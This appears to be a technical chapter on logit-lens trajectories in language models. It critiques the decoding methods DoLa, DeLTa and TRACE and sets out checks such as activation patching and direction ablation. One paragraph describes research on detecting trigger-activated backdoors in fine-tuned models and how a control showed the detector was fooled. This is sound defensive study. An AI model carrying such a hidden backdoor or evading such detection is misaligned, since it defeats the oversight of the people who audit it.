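DoLa considers only tokens whose final-layer probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Without this filter, an absurd token could be chosen because its probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million between layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the user divides the layers into ranges and picks one range using validation data. For each token it generates, DoLa then uses the layer in that range whose distribution differs most from the final layer's.

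Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both the early and final layers, while the correct answer, "Olympia", rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Their scores are 0 and 1.39, so DoLa selects "Olympia". Now suppose "Olympia" instead falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while "Seattle" rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The scores become −0.41 and 0.92, so DoLa selects "Seattle" by a wider margin than the model's own output did. DoLa helps when the correct answer gains probability late, but it reinforces the error when the correct answer leads early and loses late.

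The original DoLa paper reported that the method made LLaMA models' answers more truthful, but later results vary by model. *PruneCD* (2025) found that DoLa lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 51.55% to 50.49%. It also found that DoLa almost always chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the range was the upper half of the model and layer 0 when it was the lower half.

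He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, extend each token's trend instead of contrasting two layers. They fit a straight line to its logits from a middle layer to the last one and read the line at a virtual layer $\ell$:

$$\hat z_\ell(v)=\hat\beta_0(v)+\hat\beta_1(v)\,\ell.$$

Suppose "Seattle" has logits of 14, 15 and 16 at layers 30 to 32, and "Olympia" has 10, 13 and 15. Lines fitted to these logits reach 17 for "Seattle" and 17.7 for "Olympia" at layer 33, so "Olympia" overtakes "Seattle". Centering the logits first would not change which token scores higher.

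The lines fit well near the output, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B (1 would be a perfect fit). This is partly because a line that starts at a later layer has fewer points to fit, and a line through two points always fits perfectly.

The same study tested DoLa with early and with late layers, and also DoLa's plausibility filter alone. The TruthfulQA figures are the percentage of free-text answers that were both true and informative:

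| Model and test | Unchanged | Filter only | DoLa, early layers | DoLa, late layers | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 64.1 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 55.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 53.8 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.0 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 78.7 | 81.6 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 31.0 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 38.2 |
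| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 42.8 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |

Both methods lowered Mistral's TruthfulQA score, DoLa by 11 points and DeLTa by 7. The filter alone accounts for a good part of DeLTa's gains elsewhere. On the factual questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, DeLTa never beat the filter on any of the three models and usually tied with it exactly. The trend lines did help with reasoning, as DeLTa scored 3 to 6 points higher than the filter on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps.

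Correcting confident errors looks even harder. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies that don't change the model's weights, including DoLa. When they required a remedy to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, it removed at most about 8% of the confident errors.

### TRACE's three rules

Ranade argues that no fixed rule can work, because the true answer's score sometimes rises in the late layers and sometimes falls. TRACE therefore picks a rule for each question. It starts with a table of length-normalized log-probabilities for a given list of answers. It then computes the effective dimension of the candidate-centered scores from halfway through the model to just before the output. If the result is above 1.0015, TRACE uses the sharpest-layer rule. Otherwise, it uses a ratio computed from the model's weights to choose between signed mixing and a fallback to the embedding.

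**The sharpest layer.** At every layer after the embedding, TRACE turns the candidates' scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. It then divides the top candidate's lead over the runner-up, $m_\ell$, by the entropy $H_\ell$, which is high when the probabilities are spread out:

$$D_\ell=\frac{m_\ell}{H_\ell+0.1}.$$

The proposed answer comes from the layer with the largest $D_\ell$. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 at layer 20, the lead is 2.89, the entropy is 0.39 and $D_\ell$ is about 5.9. If their probabilities at the output are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $D_\ell$ is only 0.45 there, so the proposed answer comes from layer 20.

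TRACE accepts a proposed answer if it differs from the model's answer, the final entropy exceeds 70% of its maximum, and some layer in the second half has a lead more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the final lead. In the example, the entropy is 94% of the maximum and the lead is 5.7 times the final one, so the proposal passes if it differs from the model's answer. But the proposal need not come from the layer that meets the lead condition, so a sharp preference for one answer at layer 30 can allow a switch to a different answer from layer 3.

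**Signed mixing.** This rule compares the final scores $b$ with a second set, $t$, built from several depths. For each answer token, TRACE averages its logits at about 27%, 58%, 85% and 100% of the depth, giving more weight to later layers. It then mixes this average $\bar z$ with the final logit:

$$z^{t}(v)=(1-\alpha_v)\,z_L(v)+\alpha_v\,\bar z(v).$$

The weight $\alpha_v$ is larger for tokens whose log-probability climbs steadily, jumps or accelerates across layers. Averaging the resulting log-probabilities over an answer's tokens gives $t$.

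With the published settings, $\alpha_v$ lies between 0.54 and 0.96, so the formula always gives the average over depths more than half the weight. A growing token has lower logits at earlier layers, so a larger $\alpha_v$ usually lowers its mixed logit. This does not match Ranade's description of the method as promoting tokens with growing support while keeping every token tied to the final layer. For example, a token with logits of 4, 8, 14 and 20 at the four depths is 5 ahead at the output of a token that stays at 15. With the growing token's $\alpha_v$ at the maximum, its mixed logit is 13.3, which puts it 1.7 behind.

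TRACE keeps the model's answer unless $t$ has a larger lead between its top two candidates than $b$ has. In that case it returns the winner of

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,b+\lambda\,t,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 if $t$ gives the model's chosen answer a higher score than $b$ does, and −1 if not. With these values nothing is really mixed. The result is either $t$ alone or $2b-t$, which moves away from $t$.

The second option can select an answer that ranks below another on both scores. Suppose $b$ is (−2.0, −2.1) and $t$ is (−3.0, −3.4). The first candidate ranks higher on both, by a wider margin in $t$. But its value is lower in $t$ than in $b$, so $\lambda$ is −1, $u$ is (−1.0, −0.8), and the second candidate wins. This result depends on the overall level of $t$, which candidate centering removes as irrelevant. If both entries of $t$ were 2 higher, TRACE would keep the first candidate.

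The remaining rule keeps the model's answer if its average log-probability is at least −1, or a probability of about 37% per token. Otherwise, TRACE returns the answer with the best score at layer 0, the embedding, which its other steps leave out.

### A switch read from the weights

The ratio that chooses between signed mixing and the embedding needs no text at all:

$$I(M)=\frac{\phi_{\mathcal N}\,\phi_O}{\phi_K\,\phi_V}.$$

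Here $\phi_{\mathcal N}$ is the average size of the final normalization's learned factors. The other terms measure how much the lengths of a weight matrix's rows vary, as their standard deviation divided by their mean. $\phi_O$ is this value for the attention output matrix halfway through the model, and $\phi_K$ is the value for the key matrix, which helps determine which tokens attention draws on, at 20% of the depth. $\phi_V$ compares this variation at those two depths for the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on. Models with a ratio above 1 get signed mixing, and the rest get the embedding.

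Ranade calls 1 a natural boundary, at which late amplification balances early routing, and says that the scale of the weights affects none of the factors. That is true of three of the four factors but not of $\phi_{\mathcal N}$. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, halving the normalization factors and doubling the unembedding would leave all outputs the same but halve the ratio $I(M)$. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this would lower the ratio from 1.18 to 0.59 and switch the model's rule. The ratio may still separate the 15 models usefully, but there is no mathematical reason to put the boundary at 1. None of the models has a ratio between 0.57 and 1.18, so any boundary in that range would give the same groups.

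### What the theorem proves

The theorem behind TRACE has two parts. Part (i) concerns tables with an effective dimension of 1. It states that any score of the form $\alpha b+\beta t+\gamma$, with $\alpha+\beta>0$, has the same winner as a mixture with the single weight $\lambda=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The proof compares two candidates:

$$z_i-z_j=(\alpha+\beta)\big[(1-\lambda)(b_i-b_j)+\lambda(t_i-t_j)\big].$$

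The factor in front is positive, so it can't change which candidate is ahead. This is true of any two score vectors and doesn't depend on the effective dimension. The measured layers also stop before the output, so an effective dimension of 1 doesn't constrain $b$, and $t$ isn't a column of the table either.

Part (ii) gives a two-direction case where mixing fails. With $b=(3,2,1)$ and $t=(2,3,1)$, no mixture of $b$ and $t$ makes the third candidate win, though that candidate leads in another possible set of scores, $q=(1,1,5)$. Ranade concludes that tables with more than one direction need a different kind of correction.

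The same failure occurs with one direction. Let $b$ and $t$ both be (3, 2, 1) and let $q$ be (1, 2, 3). After centering, all three are multiples of (1, 0, −1), so their table has rank one. Every mixture of $b$ and $t$ is still (3, 2, 1), so the third candidate, which leads in $q$, can never win. The theorem therefore doesn't link the rank of the table to the correction possible for a question. To link them, $b$ and $t$ would have to lie along the same pattern as the measured layers. Mixing could then only keep the order of the candidates, reverse it or make them tie.

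Two-candidate questions meet that requirement automatically. The split on these benchmarks almost certainly just separates questions with two distinct candidates from those with longer lists, so TRACE in effect uses one procedure for pairs and another for lists.

### Results on 15 models

Ranade used the same settings for all 15 models and three benchmarks. The main measure, MC1, is the percentage of questions on which the true answer scores highest. TRACE raised it in all 45 combinations, by 12.26 points on average. A second measure, MC2, the share of probability on true answers, rose by 8.65 points. Averaging the published MC1 figures over the models gives:

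| Benchmark | Model alone | TRACE | Gain | Always the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.8 | 36.5 | 6.7 | – |
| HaluEval, question answering | 65.5 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 34.5 |
| HaluEval, summarization | 36.7 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 63.3 |

Improving all 45 combinations is a better record than DoLa or DeLTa has in the tests above. Ranade's sign test gives a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion that all 45 gains arose by chance, but it assumes the combinations are independent, and they share questions and several of the models are closely related. The sweeps that support the chosen thresholds used the same 45 combinations, which makes gains on all of them less surprising.

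Ranade ablated TRACE one part at a time. Without signed mixing, the average gain falls to 4.54 points, so that rule contributes 7.72. The embedding contributes 2.44 and the sharpest layer 2.10. Sending every question to the sharpest-layer rule loses 3.08 points on average and makes 25 combinations worse. Sending every question to the other two rules keeps 9.31 points of gain but makes nine combinations worse. So the split between pairs and lists matters for accuracy, though the theorem doesn't justify it.

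Two rows of the ablation table look wrong. Each question goes through only one rule, so the contributions should add up, and for MC1 they do. For MC2, the sharpest-layer rule contributes 1.52 points, so removing it should lower the gain from 8.65 to 7.13, but the table still lists 8.65. Forcing the embedding rule on all models also gives exactly the same two averages, 4.54 and 2.85, as removing signed mixing. That would be very unlikely if the embedding rule changed any answers in the nine models that normally use mixing.

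### Where the gains come from

TRACE's gain is largest on summarization, where 13 of the 15 models score below chance. Each question pairs a true summary with a false one, so random guessing would score 50%. Guessing on every question would raise the models' average by 13.3 points, compared with 17.0 for TRACE.

TRACE raises Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 27.4% to 59.0%, but always choosing the summary the model scored lower would give 72.6%. This reversal beats TRACE on nine of the models, ties on one and loses on five, including Gemma-3-1B, where TRACE reaches 77.4% and reversal 69.8%. Reversal requires knowing in advance that a model does worse than chance, whereas TRACE uses no labels. Still, the reversal results show that most of the errors are systematic, perhaps because the false summaries have more predictable wording. A rule that overturns many answers will therefore score well whether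 or not any layer contained the correct answer.

On HaluEval's question-answering part, most models start above chance, so neither coin tosses nor reversal can explain the average gain. Six of the models, however, have a weight ratio below 1, so all their HaluEval questions go to the embedding rule, and its scores account for their entire HaluEval gain. That gain averages 6.8 points on question answering and 11.4 on summarization.

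Attention hasn't run at the embedding, so this rule's comparison between two answers doesn't depend on the question, apart from the prompt's last token. Its success shows that the wording of some answers reveals whether they are correct, but it can't show that these models encoded the correct answer early and lost it later. Signed mixing may exploit similar cues in the other nine, and scoring the answers with the questions removed would quickly test this.

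On TruthfulQA, TRACE switches to the sharpest layer's answer on 37% of questions. The net gain is about 6.3 points, or roughly one extra correct answer for every six it changes. The other changes either replace one wrong answer with another or lose as many correct answers as they gain.

### The Year of the Snake

The best example of a true answer that is lost in later layers comes from a TruthfulQA question about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. The true answer denies that zodiac signs are correlated with personality, and six false ones name traits such as intelligent or cunning. All 15 models choose a false answer at the output. In most of them, the true answer leads or comes close at some earlier layer, and in several it holds more than 80% of the candidates' probability in the middle layers. TRACE recovers the true answer in 12 models, leaves the wrong answer in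 place in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, and picks a different wrong answer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

The middle-layer plateaus fit the idea that later layers override something the model had worked out. The very early leads are harder to believe. In LLaMA-13B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-1B, the winning score comes from layer 3, where logit-lens scores often make little sense. The true answer also differs in form from the six others, so its wording alone could set it apart at that depth. Scoring the same seven answers after an unrelated question would show how much of the early lead has to do with the Year of the Snake. The pattern is also not universal, since Ranade describes the true answer as weak throughout in Gemma-3-4B.

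TRACE is a single-author preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Ranade compares it only with the unmodified models and quotes other papers' figures for DoLa's failures, so it isn't known whether TRACE would beat DoLa or DeLTa on the same questions. Comparing them would need some care, because DoLa and DeLTa generate free text, while TRACE can only select from a list that already contains the right answer.

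## Testing whether a trajectory reflects the computation

On the Year of the Snake question, the true answer led in the middle layers of several models, but another answer led at the output. The plot supports the claim that a lens can read a preference for the true answer from the vectors at those layers. It doesn't show that later layers use this preference, or that the models ever settled on the true answer.

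### Readable, used and settled

An answer is readable at a layer if a fixed map can recover it from the vector there. A high lens score is the usual evidence, but it needs a baseline. For probes, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the researcher retrains the probe on random labels. If a probe scored 85% on the real labels and 80% on random ones, most of its success would come from its ability to fit arbitrary labels. The logit lens has nothing to train, so its baseline is its score on prompts that leave out the question.

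The model uses the answer at a layer if changing it there changes the output in the expected way. A vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so only an intervention can show that the model uses the answer.

Settling is harder to define. One useful definition is that an answer has settled at a layer if the last position already contains all the information from the prompt that determines the answer. This is more useful than asking when the answer becomes certain, because the output follows from the prompt by fixed arithmetic and is in that sense certain before the first layer runs. To test for settling at layer 20, an analyst could replace that layer's vectors at all earlier positions with those from another question of the same length. If the answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt after that layer. A lead that lasts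 from layer 20 to the output is weaker evidence, because later layers may still be using the question to maintain it.

Changes in the leading answer are ambiguous too. *What do your logits know?* asked three vision-language models whether an object was in a picture and counted how often the tuned lens switched between "yes" and "no" from one layer to the next. Switches were more frequent when the image was more degraded or the object was less prominent. The paper suggests that such images prolong the model's deliberation. But when "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, even a layer's tiny addition can reverse their order, so the count should be reported with the size of the gap between their scores.

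### Checks that leave the model unchanged

The first check compares the last column with the model's real output. If they differ, no other column is trustworthy until the analyst fixes the code. A match is only weak evidence that the earlier columns are right, because a lens that returns nonsense at layer 10 can still pass.

The next step is to repeat the analysis with a second lens. If a crossing appears with only one lens, or moves by many layers, it isn't reliable evidence about the model. But the disagreement doesn't show which lens is right. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for suppressed tokens in the language model Minerva-7B. The Jacobian lens found 14 in the first 35% of layers, compared with 12 for the logit lens, and also found more in every later part of the model. The paper cautions that the count alone doesn't show which lens is better. A lens with more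 false hits would also find more tokens.

For multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the analyst should rotate the answers so that each appears once under each letter. The same answer should lead whichever letter it is under. If "A" leads in the middle layers regardless of which answer it labels, the trajectory shows a preference for that letter or for the first position.

The next comparison uses a content-free prompt and several unrelated questions. If an answer leads with these prompts at the same layers and by about the same margin, its lead on the original question is not evidence of how the model processes that question.

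Petrowitsch and colleagues show how much a good control can change a result. They searched fine-tuned models for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One of their methods seemed to detect some backdoors because it ranked the trigger near the top. They then trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The method ranked the trigger just as high in these controls, so it was detecting what the model had learned about its training prompts rather than the backdoor.

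Finally, the analyst should repeat the analysis with different layer ranges and centering methods. A claimed change in the leading answer fails this test if it appears only after double centering or only with a particular starting layer. The effective dimension will always change somewhat, but if it is higher for one group of questions than for another, it should remain higher.

### A shuffled baseline for the effective dimension

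A low effective dimension may suggest that the candidates' scores move together across layers. One test is to shuffle each candidate's scores across layers and compare the effective dimension of the original table with that of the shuffled tables. Each candidate's row has to be shuffled separately, because reordering whole columns doesn't change the effective dimension.

The analyst shuffles each row of the candidate-centered table independently, centers each column again because it no longer sums to zero, and computes the effective dimension. Repeating this about a thousand times gives a range of values to compare with the value from the unshuffled table. Shuffling the raw scores instead would turn the rise that all candidates share into differences between them.

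For the invented table of A, B and C from the earlier sections, random sampling isn't necessary. Because some scores repeat and the order of whole columns doesn't matter, there are only 72 equally likely arrangements:

| Centering | Actual value | Average after shuffling | Range after shuffling | Arrangements at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.00–1.32 | 18 of 72 |
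| Double | 1.88 | 1.38 | 1.00–1.94 | 8 of 72 |

Neither value is unusual. The candidate-centered value stays near 1 even after shuffling, because A's average lead over C survives any reordering of their scores, so 1.15 is not evidence of coordinated movement. Double centering removes this average lead and makes the comparison more informative, although four layers are too few for a strong test. With two candidates, the test is uninformative because every shuffled table also has an effective dimension of 1.

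A real value inside the shuffled range counts against any claim of coordination. A value well below the range does not establish coordination, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighboring layers that accumulated noise produces. Simulated tables of random steps preserve that similarity, so they are the stricter comparison.

### Activation patching

Activation patching moves a vector from one run of the model into another, as in the swaps by Gupta and colleagues and by Rana. Consider two invented questions with the same four cities as options:

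| Question | A | B | C | D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: capital of France | Rome | Paris | Madrid | Berlin | B |
| Target: capital of Germany | Paris | Madrid | Rome | Berlin | D |

The analyst runs the model on the source question and saves the vector at the last position after some layer. During the target run, the analyst replaces the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one, and the later layers continue from there.

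If the model still answers D, the saved vector did not decide the answer. If it answers B, the vector carried the letter, or the idea of the second option. The most interesting result would be A, which stands for Paris in the target question. That would mean the vector carried "Paris", or at least the question about France, and later layers found the matching letter.

Repeating this patching at every layer would help determine whether a late jump in the lens means the model chose its answer late or only translated it into a letter late. If patching produced A at layers before the jump, the vectors there would already contain what the model needs to choose Paris. But this result wouldn't show whether the model had already worked out "Paris" by then.

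The size of the effect also matters. Let $g$ be the output logit of B minus that of D. The share of the difference between the two runs that patching reproduces is

$$E_\ell=\frac{g^{\text{patched}}_\ell-g^{\text{target}}}{g^{\text{source}}-g^{\text{target}}}.$$

A value of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it moved the gap all the way to its value in the source run. After the last layer, $E_\ell$ is always 1, as in Rana's study, so a rise toward 1 near the output is expected. $E_\ell$ is also 1 at any layer if the analyst replaces the vectors at every position. As a control, patching from a source question whose answer is also Berlin under D should leave the target's answer unchanged.

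A patch may have no effect because it was applied in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues note that the researcher must choose the layer, component and token position, and that this choice can confound the result. A patch at the last position would miss information that attention doesn't collect from an earlier token until the final layers.

### Removing a direction

Ablation removes part of a vector and leaves the rest. To remove a direction $w$ from a vector $h$, the analyst subtracts the component of $h$ along it:

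$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

In amnesic probing, a trained probe supplies the direction to remove. Barez and colleagues explain that if the output gets worse, the removed information contributed to it. If nothing changes, the model may still use the information, because it can have a second copy or another route to the same answer. The removal can also leave some of the information in place or damage something else. Removing another candidate's direction by the same amount is a useful control.

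A component that the logit lens measures also affects the output directly, so removing it can give a misleading result. Suppose that $w$ is the unembedding row for "Paris" and that the component along $w$ adds 4 to the "Paris" logit at layer 20. The residual stream carries this component to the end unless a later layer cancels it, so removing it lowers the final logit by 4, ignoring normalization, even if no later layer reads it. The lower score shows that the component reached the output, but not that the model computed anything with it. A better test is to change one word's component inside the model and measure the effect on a different word's logit.

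### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues did this with Jacobian-lens directions. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, they exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's vectors. For the directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ of the two words, they first found the coordinates $c_s$ and $c_t$ that best describe the vector along those directions. They then exchanged them:

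$$h'=h+(c_t-c_s)\,v_s+(c_s-c_t)\,v_t.$$

If the vector contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", after the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of the vector stays the same. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

On 50 such two-step questions, the swap put the expected new answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, it took effect about 17 percent earlier than a direct swap of the answers. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate word before it has the answer. If the swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction already contained some "8", both swaps would take effect at the same depth.

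Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the same concept has an effect outside these directions. They built a separate vector for each intermediate concept by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply it. Up to 25 Jacobian-lens directions explained only about 10–15% of that vector's variance. On 90 questions, swapping only the part explained by these directions changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they held the relevant Jacobian-lens coordinates at their normal values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the part that the lens can read.

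The method is less reliable for other concepts. In another experiment, the team swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in prompts that asked for facts about them. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of the 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. The failures with numbers could mean that the model computes with small numbers in some other way, or that the lens has the wrong directions for them.

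### The same word, used and unused

The clearest evidence that a word can be readable without the model using it comes from eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was readable in the Jacobian lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or identify a sentence in another language. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the vectors at the question's tokens. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in Spanish and identified an inserted French sentence.

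The lens reading alone could not distinguish these cases. The swap changed only the question's tokens, so the model may have taken the language from the passage itself when continuing the text. Either way, the readable word at those positions didn't determine what the model wrote next.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at roughly the right column, although no line lengths appeared in the lens. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the model had to state the length of a line, the numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

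A word that can be read from the activations may play different roles at different layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave sentences that implied a concept, such as France, to Sonnet 4.5 and asked it either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the "France" direction between about layers 38 and 54 had almost no effect on naming the concept, but made the model roughly five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say the word in both tasks. The direction apparently helped the model avoid the word in the earlier layers and say it in the later ones, so an analyst who took every high score for "France" as support for that answer would misread the earlier layers.

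### What carries over to the logit lens

These experiments show that some readable words take part in the computation, but they do not validate every logit-lens trajectory. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the interventions with directions from all three lenses. On the two-step questions, removing a Jacobian-lens direction changed the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as removing a logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Jacobian-lens swaps also changed the answer substantially more often in all three Claude models.

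So the logit lens's directions have some effect, but they often seem to differ from the direction that matters most. This gap shrinks in later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' directions for the same word were almost unrelated around layer 38, reached a cosine similarity of about 0.7 by layer 58, and nearly coincided in the last few layers. The intervention results therefore support late logit-lens readings better than early ones.

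The swaps also concern intermediate words more than competing answers. They show that the model uses "spider" to find the number of legs, but not that an answer with a small lead at layer 50 influences the final choice. To test that, an analyst would have to strengthen or weaken the lead and check whether the output changes by more than the residual stream would carry forward anyway.

Results on Claude may not hold for other models either. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* concludes that the Jacobian lens in Minerva-7B is useful mainly for reading and less for intervening, but it also says the automatic verdict in its causal test is unreliable.

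### How much information a trajectory keeps

A trajectory can also contain a lot of information unrelated to the answer. *What do your logits know?* measured this with computer-generated scenes of colored objects and questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" The researchers trained probes to predict facts about the scene from the model's full vectors, its tuned-lens trajectories and its final logits. The table gives results for linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column is the average error in predicting the number of objects other than the one in the question, so lower is better.

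| What the probe received | Object's color | Object's size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Full vector at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Trajectories of all forms of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 87% | 0.74 |
| Trajectories of the top two tokens, "yes" and "no" | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of the same two tokens | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
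| As many top final logits as there are scores in the two trajectories | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |

The two final logits contain little beyond the answer, but their trajectories reveal the object's size 81% of the time, even though most questions don't mention size. The full vector contains more than the trajectories do, especially about the rest of the scene. Surprisingly, the same number of scores from the final layer alone (last row) reveals about as much about the object as the trajectories do, and only somewhat less about the background.

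According to the paper, many of these facts stay readable all the way to the output but don't in practice change the model's probability of answering "yes". So even if a classifier can predict something from a trajectory, such as whether an answer is wrong, that isn't evidence that the model's choice depended on it. The study used the tuned lens on three vision-language models, so the amounts could differ for logit-lens trajectories or for text-only models.

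### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| The last column differs from the model's output | A code error, such as normalizing twice | Compare with the output scores from the same run |
| Two lenses put a crossing at different depths | Bias or a change of coordinates affects at least one lens | Patch at both depths and see where the output starts to follow |
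| "A" leads in the middle layers on most questions | A preference for the letter or the first position | Rotate the answers through the labels |
| One answer leads early whatever the question | A common word, distinctive wording or lens bias | Score the same answers after content-free and unrelated prompts |
| The leader changes only after double centering | The entries measure distance from each candidate's own average | Look at the gaps between candidates within each layer |
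| The effective dimension is close to 1 | Only two candidates, a constant lead or accumulated noise | Count the candidates, double-center, and compare with shuffled and simulated tables |
| An answer jumps to first place late | A late choice, or a late translation into a letter | Patch between questions with the same options in a different order |
| The right answer leads midway and then loses | Later layers override it, or never use the early preference | Strengthen the preference at that layer and see whether the output follows |
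| Removing an answer's direction lowers only that answer's score | The residual stream carries the change straight to the output | Swap an intermediate word and watch a different word |
| Removing a direction has no effect | The model has another copy, or the direction is wrong | Remove it at several layers and positions, then patch whole vectors |
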